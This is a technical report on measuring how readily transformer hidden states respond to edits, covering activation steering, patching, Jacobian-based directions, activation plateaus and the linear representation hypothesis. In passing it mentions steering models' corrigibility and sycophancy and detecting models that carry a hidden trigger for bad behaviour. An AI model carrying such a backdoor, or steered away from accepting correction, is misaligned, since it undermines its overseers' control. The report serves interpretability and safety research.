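# Measuring the Plasticity of Intermediate Representations in Neural Networks, and Its Relation to Activation Steering

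## What does it mean for an intermediate representation to be plastic?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a vector, or list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The vectors between the input and the output are the network's intermediate representations, also called hidden states or activations. The three terms are interchangeable here. A researcher can pause a network partway through a run, alter one of these vectors and let the run continue. The plasticity of an intermediate representation, as the term is used here, is how readily someone can change or reinterpret the vector in a way that affects what the network computes afterwards.

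Plasticity matters both for controlling neural networks and for understanding them. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by modifying its hidden states while it runs, so its effectiveness is limited by how those states respond to modification. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, make the same kind of change to learn what a hidden state represents. Most of the evidence comes from transformer language models.

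### One sentence in a transformer

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word is one token, which gives four positions. A lookup table supplies a starting vector for each position. The starting vector at "in" contains no information about the Colosseum or Italy, so the layers have to bring that information there.

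Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as their fundamental action. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately, and it often retrieves factual knowledge, according to a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Both parts add their output to the vector already in place. If hₖ is the vector at one position after layer k, aₖ the attention output and mₖ the MLP output, then

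hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

and, going all the way back to the starting vector h₀,

hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₖ + mₖ).

This running sum is the residual stream, and a hidden state is its value at one layer and one position. The formulas leave out normalisation, a rescaling step. In a simplified account of the example, MLPs add facts about the landmark at the position of "Colosseum", and attention heads carry the relevant ones to "in". After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at "in" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and "Rome" gets the highest score.

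Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can add a vector to it in the same way a layer adds its output, and every later layer receives that vector. Elhage and colleagues note that added information stays in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. The added vector also shares the stream with many other signals. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the MLPs so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

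### Adding a vector

The simplest edit is additive steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original hidden state, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The most common way to obtain v is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They took multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy and wrote each one out twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (x⁺) and once ending in the letter of the opposite answer (x⁻). The steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states at the answer letter:

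v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, including the topic and wording of the question, but not the difference between the letters. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) therefore randomises which letter goes with the behaviour, so that v does not become a vector for "A" over "B".

Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer of two Llama 2 chat models. The effects were largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the smaller model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger. Hidden states responded unevenly. When the 13-billion-parameter model was steered at layer 13 with no system prompt, the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility (acceptance of correction) was 0.45 with the steering vector multiplied by α = −1, 0.57 without steering, and 0.83 at α = +1. For sycophancy the figures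 were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered the probability it was meant to raise. Larger multipliers damaged the quality of free-form text, so the researchers limited the range.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out that the scale of the residual stream varies with depth and architecture, so the same α can be a small edit in one layer and a large one in another. It therefore also reports η, the size of the edit relative to the typical size of the hidden state at that layer. Token position matters too, and a researcher may extract v at one token and add it at another.

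### Swapping, reading and the idea of a direction

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one saved from another run. In the running example, the experimenter saves the model's hidden states on "The Louvre is in", then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the saved state carried information about the landmark that later layers use. Experimenters commonly report the fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes, where 0 means none of it and 1 means all of it. Patching from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether the state is necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.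 If an answer depends on two components together, breaking either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back. A patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a state is inert. One advantage of patching over steering is that the new vector comes from a real run, whereas h + αv may be a vector that no ordinary input produces.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a property from hidden states without changing them. For example, a probe trained on thousands of states from sentences about landmarks can learn to name the country. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it, because a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses, and because the probe may rely on a correlated property. Barez and colleagues recommend two checks. The first is to fit the same probe to random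 labels and measure its accuracy. The second, amnesic probing, removes the probe's direction from the hidden state and tests whether behaviour changes, though if it doesn't, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere. These concerns need not matter when the goal is only detection. The survey describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in which a difference of two mean activations identified the triggered inputs almost perfectly. That vector has the same form as a contrastive steering vector, but the detection result doesn't show what adding it to the residual stream would do.

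Researchers usually expect a direction that is good for reading to also be good for writing because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. On this view, the projection of h onto a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction strengthens it. The weak version of the hypothesis holds that some concepts work this way, and the strong version holds that all of them do and that a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. Successful steering and linear probing support the weak version. Documented cases of concepts that lie along curves or spread over several interacting subspaces count against the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformer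 language models, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range.

Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes between a linear classifier being able to tell a concept's values apart and the concept having a consistent direction, and notes that the former does not guarantee a direction that can be used for manipulation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. This seems right, and it applies equally to claims about plasticity. For example, "refusal is a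 direction" and "refusal is easy to steer" both fail to specify the model, the location in it and the prompts.

### Three meanings of plasticity

In machine learning, "plasticity" most often refers to a network's ability to keep learning. A network trained on a long series of tasks can become worse at learning new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrates this on a sequence of thousands of image-classification tasks from ImageNet. In bad cases, the experienced network learns a new task less well than a freshly initialised one. Researchers do not agree on how to measure plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that use learning speed, final performance after a fixed budget, and performance relative to a fresh network. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity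 and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) scores a single update from 0 to 1 as one minus the ratio of the loss after it to the loss before it, with negative values set to zero. A survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), finds no unified definition and proposes a general one.

Two of the usual indicators of plasticity are computed from hidden activations, so they might seem to suit intermediate representations. The fraction of active units is the share of neurons whose output is above zero for a given input. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines stable rank using a matrix with one row of features per input. Stable rank is the number of singular values, added from the largest down, needed to exceed 99% of the sum of all the matrix's singular values. A low stable rank means that the representations vary along only a few directions.

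Neither indicator takes into account what the network is supposed to learn, and Wang and colleagues prove that this is a defect in rank measures. In one of their constructions, a small network has n possible inputs, a hidden layer of rank n − 2, which is close to the maximum, and output weights of zero. The hidden layer gives no response to two of the inputs, and the new task requires a non-zero output on exactly those two. Gradient descent then makes no progress at any learning rate, whereas in a sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights, a single step very probably removes nearly all of the loss. The example is artificial, as Wang and colleagues say, but it shows that a representation can have high rank and still be useless for a particular task. The same caution applies to inferring steerability from the geometry of hidden states alone.

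Plasticity can also mean how strongly a computation responds to its input. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (Odonnat, Chapel and colleagues, 2026) defines the plasticity of a transformer component as its average rate of change, and a footnote places loss of plasticity in a separate literature. A component can be plastic in this sense without any learning taking place.

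The remaining meaning, which this report uses, is how easily someone can edit or reinterpret a hidden state while the weights stay fixed. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares ways of adapting a model by what they modify. Fine-tuning modifies the weights, prompting modifies the input, and steering modifies the intermediate activations, so steering's effect is local and the user can undo it by no longer adding the vector. A model with frozen weights does not learn in the continual-learning sense, but its hidden states may still be very easy to steer.

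The other two meanings are still relevant to steerability. An edit has no effect if later layers do not respond to it, so responsiveness is necessary. It is far from sufficient, though, because a computation that amplifies every disturbance would be highly responsive but hard to control. Learning matters because training produces both the hidden states and the layers that use them. But stable rank and the fraction of active units involve no edit and no target behaviour, so neither can replace a measure of steerability.

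### What can be measured instead

No standard metric exists for the plasticity of a hidden state. Interpretability research in general also lacks standard metrics. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers judge steering vectors by the change in behaviour they cause, and circuits (the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour) by how faithfully they reproduce that behaviour, even when both are used to control the same model. Continual-learning researchers have studied plasticity for longer, but Yuan and colleagues still describe how to quantify it accurately as an open question.

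This report groups what researchers can measure into four kinds: the size of the response, movement towards a target, use by later computation, and stability across contexts. The grouping is not an established taxonomy, but it separates results that the single word "plastic" would conflate. For example, if someone edits the hidden state at "Colosseum" to make it represent the Louvre, the effect could be measured in each of these four ways.

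The size of the response is how much an edit of a given size changes the later hidden states or the output probabilities, regardless of the direction of the change. A large response may only mean that the edit disrupted the model, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares its steering vectors with random vectors of the same length. If a random vector changes the output as much as the Louvre vector does, the size of the change is not evidence of control.

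Movement towards a target is how much "Paris" gains on "Rome" as α rises. This is steerability in the ordinary sense, and one way to measure it is the slope of behaviour against steering strength. In the sycophancy result above, this kind of measure is near zero or slightly negative, although the same method moved corrigibility a long way.

Even a strong shift towards "Paris" doesn't show that later layers treated the landmark as a different one, because the added vector may contain a component that the final matrix converts directly into a higher score for the word "Paris". To test whether later layers use the edited value, an experimenter can ask the model a question that depends on the new landmark indirectly, such as which river runs nearby. If the answer changes from the Tiber to the Seine, that is much better evidence that they do. Arithmetic allows a stricter test, where the experimenter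 overwrites a stored number and checks whether later steps calculate from the new one.

An edit is stable across contexts if it has the same effect in other sentences, at other positions and under paraphrase. Heimersheim and Nanda limit every patching result to the distribution of prompts it was measured on, and steering results should be limited in the same way until someone has tested them more widely. If the Louvre edit works in "The Colosseum is in" and fails in "My aunt sent a postcard from the Colosseum, which is in", the experimenter has changed one answer but has not found a reliable way to change which landmark the model represents.

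## How strongly does a network respond to a small change in a hidden state?

The size of the response looks like the easiest of the four quantities to measure. Someone changes a vector by a known amount, records how far a later vector moves, and divides the second distance by the first. Odonnat and colleagues turned this ratio into a metric and named it plasticity. It applies to one module of a transformer at a time, such as an attention module or one of the two linear layers in an MLP:

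P(f) = E[ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ ]

Here x and y are two different inputs to the module f, each a whole sequence of token vectors. The symbol ‖·‖ stands for length (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), and E stands for the average over pairs. If two inputs are 10 apart and their outputs are 25 apart, that pair contributes 2.5. On average, the module amplifies differences if its plasticity is above 1 and shrinks them if it is below 1, though individual pairs can behave differently.

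The plasticity P(f) cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant of f, which is the smallest number K for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ holds for every pair of inputs. Dividing both sides by ‖x − y‖ shows that no pair has a ratio above K, and P(f) is an average of these ratios, so P(f) ≤ K. A module can have a very large Lipschitz constant but modest plasticity, because K depends on the largest ratio rather than the typical one. For a linear layer f(x) = Wx, the outputs differ by W(x − y), so K is the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector.

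Odonnat and colleagues derived a bound of this kind for each module. They used the bounds to predict that attention would respond most strongly, followed by the feedforward layers (the linear layers of the MLP) and then the LayerNorms, which rescale each token vector and so limit how far a difference can grow. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so they had to assume token vectors of limited length. They tested the prediction with 12,800 ImageNet images as x and images from other datasets as y. The order held in pretrained vision transformers on all 11 benchmarks. It also held in DINOv3, a 7-billion-parameter vision model trained without labels, and in the small language model GPT-2.

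They then finetuned one kind of module at a time, in about 1,000 runs, and averaged the accuracy over the benchmarks:

| Module | Plasticity in vision transformers | Accuracy after finetuning only this module |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | above 1 (highest) | 90.8% |
| First feedforward layer | above 1 | 90.7% |
| Second feedforward layer | above 1 | 90.3% |
| LayerNorm before the feedforward layers | below 1 | 89.9% |
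| LayerNorm before attention | below 1 | 89.8% |

The top and bottom modules in the table differ by one percentage point, though the gap widens on harder tasks. On a dataset of sketches, with the Adam optimiser, attention reached 69.0% and the two LayerNorms reached 63.1% and 64.0%. LayerNorms also have far fewer parameters than the other modules, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Attention and the feedforward layers are the same size and rank in the same order, but the average gaps between them are half a point or less.

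These results concern how well a module adapts when training changes its weights, and they apply poorly to edits of a hidden state. Each pair x and y comes from different real images, so the differences between them are large and natural, while an edit may be small or unnatural. A module's ratio also differs from the ratio for the residual stream, where a change δ becomes δ + f(h + δ) − f(h) after the module. The δ term remains even if the module does not respond at all. The main experiments compare plasticity with finetuning accuracy, not with steering. The Jacobian, which is closely related to the plasticity metric, has been tested directly against steering.

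### One direction at a time

An average over pairs hides which changes matter. Let g be the function that the later layers compute from a hidden state h, with the rest of the prompt fixed. For a small change δ,

g(h + δ) ≈ g(h) + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output changes with the j-th component of h. For a direction v of length 1, ‖Jv‖ is the sensitivity of the network in that direction. The direction with the highest sensitivity is the top right singular vector of J, and its sensitivity is the largest singular value. If g is smooth, the highest value that this reaches over all hidden states is the Lipschitz constant of g.

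J also gives the average size of the response to a unit push v in a random direction. In d dimensions, each squared component of v averages 1/d and the products of different components average zero, so the mean of ‖Jv‖² is the sum of all squared entries of J divided by d. The square root of that mean is the root-mean-square response.

The average and maximum responses do not measure how strongly a particular behaviour will respond. Suppose a network's hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its later layers output (0.5·h₁, 10·h₂). The squared entries of J sum to 100.25, so the root-mean-square response to a unit push is √(100.25/2), or about 7.1. If the behaviour of interest is the first output, the best unit push is along h₁ and moves that output by 0.5, about a fourteenth of the average response. A push along h₂, the most sensitive direction, does not move it at all. Changing the coefficient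 10 to 0.1 would reduce the root-mean-square response to about 0.36 without changing the experimenter's control over the first output.

Choosing the target before measuring solves this problem. If the target is a score s = w·g(h), a small change δ shifts it by w·Jδ, which equals (Jᵀw)·δ. The unit change that raises the score most therefore points along Jᵀw and raises it by ‖Jᵀw‖. In the example, w is (1, 0) and Jᵀw is (0.5, 0), so the score rises by 0.5.

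### Steering along the most sensitive directions

Unlike in the example, training might make a network most sensitive to the directions that decide its behaviour. An experimenter could then find good steering vectors without choosing a target. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand tried this by steering with the top right singular vectors of the Jacobian from an earlier layer to a later one.

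Power iteration finds the vectors. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by JᵀJ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. In the two-output example, a single multiplication turns (1, 1) into (0.25, 100), which points almost entirely along h₂. In a language model, the procedure takes roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, without constructing the full matrix.

These vectors steered Qwen3-14B more strongly than contrastive activation addition across seven evaluations of risky AI behaviour, and they transferred better from one evaluation to another. They did nearly as well as MELBO, which needs more compute because it uses nonlinear optimisation to search for the vector that changes the later layer most. MELBO did modestly better when a language model judged sampled text.

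This is good evidence that sensitivity helps to locate steerable directions, but weaker evidence that the more sensitive of two directions is the more steerable one, because the vectors were chosen partly by their effect on behaviour. *Power Steering*, a longer account of the method, describes a comparison on corrigibility in which each layer-to-layer method supplied 12 vectors, and the experimenter kept the one that shifted the answers furthest and most evenly. For power steering, that was vector 9. In a wider search, lower-ranked vectors sometimes changed the output probabilities more than the top one did. A large change in those probabilities sometimes amounted to new formatting, or to one nonsensical token followed by nearly the usual text. At large strengths, the layer-to-layer vectors also produced many more replies that chose neither answer, which the contrastive vector did not do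 at any strength.

The method's clearest success was in arithmetic. When given problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?", Qwen3-1.7B-Base copied the pattern of the earlier answers and got about 6% right. The best vector from a search over 378 pairs of layers made the model work through the steps and raised its accuracy to 90%. The same vector lowered accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%, perhaps because the steering strength suited only the first kind of problem. On stories and code, the sensitive directions mostly changed style and format.

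So the Jacobian is useful for generating candidate directions, but researchers still have to test how they affect behaviour. A later section covers how closely sensitivity and steerability correlate across many directions.

### Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what a direction generally does with what the model happens to be doing in that prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, separated the two by averaging. Working at Anthropic, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they computed one matrix for each layer ℓ:

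J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here t is the token position of a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ, and t′ is the position, either the same or later, where the effect on the final hidden state is measured. The average is over both positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, from text that resembles pretraining data. J_ℓ estimates how a small change at layer ℓ typically shifts the final hidden state at the same position or a later one.

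Gurnee and colleagues connect the matrix J_ℓ to words by multiplying it by W_U, the unembedding matrix, which produces the logits and has one row per vocabulary token. Apart from normalisation, a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final state, so it is a target score of the form w·g(h), with w equal to the row. The direction at layer ℓ that raises the logit most, on average, is therefore the matching row of W_U J_ℓ. They call these rows Jacobian-lens vectors. Each is tied to a single token and can be used for both reading and steering.

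Averaging a direction's effect across contexts can hide strong responses, because opposite effects cancel. A direction that raises a word's logit by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half has an average effect of zero.

The main causal test swaps one concept for another in a hidden state. Swapping "spider" for "ant" exchanges the amounts of their two lens vectors in the state and leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Neither animal appears in the prompt, so the swap altered an intermediate step. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap made the new answer the top one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers,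 which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer and that the effect was not simply due to the "ant" vector containing some of the "6" vector.

A harder test applies the same swap to several questions. Replacing France with China should change the answers about the capital, language and continent, and in that example it did. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original hidden state contained little of the vector being replaced.

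Two edits of the same size, made from the same concept, can differ more than tenfold in how often they work. Gurnee and colleagues found this in the experiment that bears most directly on sensitivity. They took a vector for a whole concept from the model's hidden states on prompts of the form "Tell me about" the concept, and split it into a combination of 16 lens vectors, which carried only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They then had the model think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped in another item. With all edits rescaled to the same magnitude, a swap along the lens part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a swap along the remainder.

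In the middle layers, the weights of the next MLP also amplify lens vectors. The MLP's output is about 10 times as large for a lens vector as for a typical random direction of equal length. The directions that single neurons write to are not amplified in this way. High sensitivity here coincides with control, unlike in the two-output example. This measurement only approximates the response in a real context, because it passes each direction through the MLP by itself.

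The response also depends on the task. For a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states changed the model's answer about the passage's language, and changed the famous author it named from García Márquez to Hugo. When the model had to continue the passage, the same swap had no effect, and it went on in fluent Spanish. The lens detected "Spanish" in the hidden states in both cases. A single sensitivity score for that hidden state would average over tasks that depend on the edited direction and tasks that don't.

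A method can predict the next token better than another while finding directions that affect the output less. Two methods older than the Jacobian lens show this. The logit lens applies W_U directly to an intermediate state, as if J_ℓ were the identity. The tuned lens learns a map for each layer that predicts the model's output. Both predict the next token better than the Jacobian lens through most of the network. But on two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the direction found by either older method.

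The Jacobian lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black", and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It also averages effects over all later positions, so it doesn't show how quickly an effect fades. In *J-space, open models*, Elie split this average by distance on six open models, in experiments that an AI agent ran almost autonomously. At most a quarter of a push's immediate effect reached the next token, and in the deepest layers only 3–6% did.

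The lens can describe any direction, so it can also be used to check a steering vector from another source with little compute. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by the dot product of their lens vectors with a given direction, to show which words the direction makes a model more likely to produce. Before any steering, this can show that a supposed honesty vector mainly promotes the word "honest".

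### Plasticity in bits

Every measure so far depends on the lengths of vectors. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity without them, as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. Their building block is mutual information, which is how many bits of uncertainty about one variable disappear when someone learns another. Let O[a:b] be the observations from step a to step b, and A[c:d] the actions from step c to step d. Then

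I(O[a:b] → A[c:d]) = Σᵢ I(O[a:min(b,i)] ; Aᵢ | O[1:a−1], A[1:i−1])

where i runs from the larger of a and c up to d. Each term counts how much the observations in the window so far tell about action i, beyond what earlier observations and actions already told. Abel and colleagues call the sum generalized directed information. An agent's plasticity is the largest value the sum takes over a chosen set of environments. An agent that copies a fair coin toss at every step has a plasticity of one bit per step, and an agent that always does the same thing has none.

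Abel and colleagues also sketch a version of their measure that replaces the agent's actions with its internal state. This is the closest their paper comes to a measure for a hidden layer, but it captures how much inputs affect the state, while editing depends on how much the state affects what comes after it. To measure that, one could treat the later layers as the agent, the edited hidden state as its observation, and the output token as its action.

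The definition needs finite sets of signals, but hidden states are continuous, so the experimenter would have to pick a list of edits or divide the space into cells. The experimenter would also have to fix the token positions at which edits occur and at which responses count. The set of environments becomes the set of ways in which the experimenter may choose edits, and the choice must involve chance. Abel and colleagues prove that a deterministic environment always gives zero plasticity, since nothing could have turned out differently. A single fixed edit on a fixed prompt would therefore score zero, however large its effect.

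Suppose the prompt is again "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter chooses with equal probability among four edits to the hidden state, meant to make the landmark the Louvre, Big Ben, the Brandenburg Gate or the Colosseum. If the model answers Paris, London, Berlin and Rome respectively, the edit can be identified from the output, and the plasticity is 2 bits. If the model answers Rome every time, the plasticity is 0. If two of the edits give Paris and the other two give Rome, the plasticity is 1 bit.

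Unlike the Jacobian, this number does not change if someone multiplies all the outputs by 10. But like the Jacobian, it does not measure whether the outputs match their targets. A model that answers Berlin for the Louvre and Paris for the Brandenburg Gate also scores 2 bits, and so does one that answers with four unrelated words. The score also depends heavily on the list of edits. Four edits can never give more than 2 bits, 1,024 edits could give 10, and adding environments to the set never lowers the result.

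Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, which is the environment's influence over what the agent does. This theorem does suit steering well, because we can treat the experimenter as the environment and the later layers as the agent. The plasticity of the later layers is then exactly the experimenter's influence over the output, in bits.

This quantity is hard to compute. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) give a procedure for finding the behaviour that maximises a step-by-step version of it, and test the procedure on three small simulated environments. A direct search would have to compare exponentially many combinations in the number of possible next states, so they use dynamic programming to prune the search. Their largest environment has 35 states, whereas a hidden state in Qwen3-14B is a vector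 of 5,120 continuous numbers. They leave neural networks to future work.

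## What happens when the change is large?

A derivative describes the response to a very small push, but a steering vector can be as long as the hidden state it modifies. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) approximates the effect of steering on the logits as αJv, where J is the Jacobian at the original hidden state, and does so only near a reference distribution. The exact effect depends on the Jacobian at every point along the way:

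g(h + αv) − g(h) = ∫₀^α J(h + tv) v dt

The Jacobian at h gives only the starting value, at t = 0. If J stays roughly constant along the push, αJv is a good prediction, but if J varies, the prediction can be far too low or too high. Suppose a network has a single hidden number x and the output 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 around x = 0.5. At x = 0 the slope is 0.066, so the derivative predicts that a push of 1 will raise the output by 0.066, but it actually rises by 0.99. At x = 0.5 the slope is 2.5, so the predicted rise for the same push is 2.5, but the actual rise is only 0.5.

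### Activation plateaus

Hidden states in the early layers of language models often respond in a similar way. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) takes the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer, moves gradually from one to the other, and measures the model's output at each step. The output hardly changes over long stretches of the path, called activation plateaus, and then shifts abruptly, typically once. Dissimilar prompts lie in different regions, which seem to match differences in meaning.

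Plateaus form during training. Randomly initialised models don't have them, and in OLMo-7B the boundaries between plateaus sharpen as training goes on. Plateaus are also much larger than the regions where a network is exactly linear. Along a path that crosses one plateau boundary, hundreds or thousands of MLP gates (units that turn on or off with the sign of their input) switch, and nearly all of those switches have little effect on the output.

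In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim report on work at Apollo Research, Stefan measured how far a hidden state in GPT-2 small can move before the model's output changes much. Stefan ran the model on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's 768-dimensional hidden state, just after the first layer, towards a random vector while keeping its length fixed. The change in output was measured by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the edited and unedited runs, which is 0 when they match and grows as they differ. For states from real text, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, by which point the state had moved by 2·sin(20°), or 68%, of its length. When the rotation started from a random vector with the mean and covariance of real states, the divergence rose immediately.

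These hidden states would therefore appear rigid in a small-perturbation test, although a somewhat larger edit changes the output completely. The size of edit at which the output starts to change is more informative. Stefan measured this as the angle or distance at which the KL divergence passes 0.5. That measurement does not transfer directly to ordinary steering, which is usually done in the middle layers and often at many token positions at once.

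### Sensitive directions

In the same model, the plateau seemed to end sooner in some directions than in others. Rotating one real state towards another real state changed the output at a smaller angle than rotating it towards a random vector. Stefan also mixed one of these directions towards a real state with two random ones, and sensitivity appeared to peak locally at the unmixed direction. Testing only two random directions in a 768-dimensional space is weak evidence for such a peak.

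The result also depends on the choice of random vectors. Vectors drawn evenly from all directions affect the output much less than vectors with the covariance of real states, so the effect of almost any meaningful direction seems unusually large by comparison. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, and Stefan then added a note that baseline effects might explain much of the original difference.

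Lee and Heimersheim used the baseline to study sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary. Errors in the rebuilt states had seemed to disturb GPT-2 far more than they should, but they no longer seemed to when compared with the new baseline. The dictionary directions affected the output, and the effect was stronger for directions from autoencoders that use fewer of them per state.

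### Does the network correct errors?

Stefan explains both results as error correction. His explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than its hidden state has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Reading one feature therefore also picks up a little of many others. Suppressing small readings would keep this interference from building up across layers.

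Suppose later layers respond to a feature only when its reading rises by at least 0.2. A push of length 1 along that feature's direction raises the reading by 1, which is enough. A random push of the same length in 768 dimensions changes a typical reading by about 1/√768, or 0.036, so it would have to be more than five times as long to reach 0.2. This would explain why a real state sits on a plateau, and why a push concentrated on a few features moves it off the plateau sooner than a random push does.

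The theory also predicts plateaus around artificial hidden states built from the right features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested this with sparse-autoencoder directions. States built without regard to how the directions relate to each other had weaker plateaus than random vectors did. Respecting some of those relations strengthened the plateaus, but they were still only as strong as those around random vectors. Either the autoencoder's directions are not the features that GPT-2 corrects towards, or a real state contains structure that a list of active features leaves out.

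Stefan suggests that GPT-2 may just behave strangely on vectors unlike any that occurred in training. This simpler explanation could account for the contrast between real and random starting points without any correction mechanism. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts the theory because she thinks using error correction to compensate for interference is probably not worth the overhead. She expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, where it is most needed, but not in the MLP neurons.

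Depth alone could also sharpen the boundaries. The Jacobian of several layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so their effects compound. If each of ten layers shrinks a difference by 20% inside a region, about a tenth of the difference remains. If each layer stretches a difference by 20% near a boundary, the difference grows about sixfold. Training a model to tell prompts apart could produce this pattern even without a need to clean up noise. The evidence for the plateaus is much stronger than the evidence for any of these explanations.

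### One vector for four tasks

On a plateau, a strong enough push has an effect that a weaker one lacks. Changing the strength of a push can also change which effect it has. In the note *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find a single vector v₁ and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding v₁ at each strength steers a language model for one of four tasks and not the other three. One of the tasks is to give responses with negative sentiment, as judged by a language model. The training objective made the desired responses more likely and included a KL penalty.

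In a second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer well for a different task. Their sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

The experiments challenge two claims that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024 as part of the linear representation hypothesis. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector along a feature's direction means more of the same feature. In Hewitt's first experiment, a longer vector means a different task instead. The second experiment contradicts "composition as addition", the claim that a network represents two features together by the sum of their vectors.

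Nothing exotic is needed to produce such behaviour. Suppose the later layers compute three task scores from a hidden state (x₁, x₂):

t₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
t₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
t₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Starting from (0, 0), the vector (1, 0) raises only t₁, and (0, 1) raises only t₂. Their sum, (1, 1), leaves both at zero and raises t₃. Strength also matters, since (2, 0) raises both t₁ and t₃. Many MLPs contain units of this kind, and a real network has many thousands of them that gradient descent can use.

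One objection is that Hewitt's vectors behave strangely because he optimised them to. A search through thousands of dimensions may find directions that no ordinary input uses, while the hypothesis is about the features that a network does use. Hewitt replies that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences of means while preserving text quality, and that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object. He argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it formally and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples.

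Hewitt's point about the missing definition is fair, but his experiments show only that some directions have different effects at different strengths, not how many do. He accepts that other directions may be truly linear, so the weak version of the hypothesis could still be true. His results do rule out the common inference from "adding v makes the model do X" to "the direction of v represents X", because v₁ would then have to represent four things at once.

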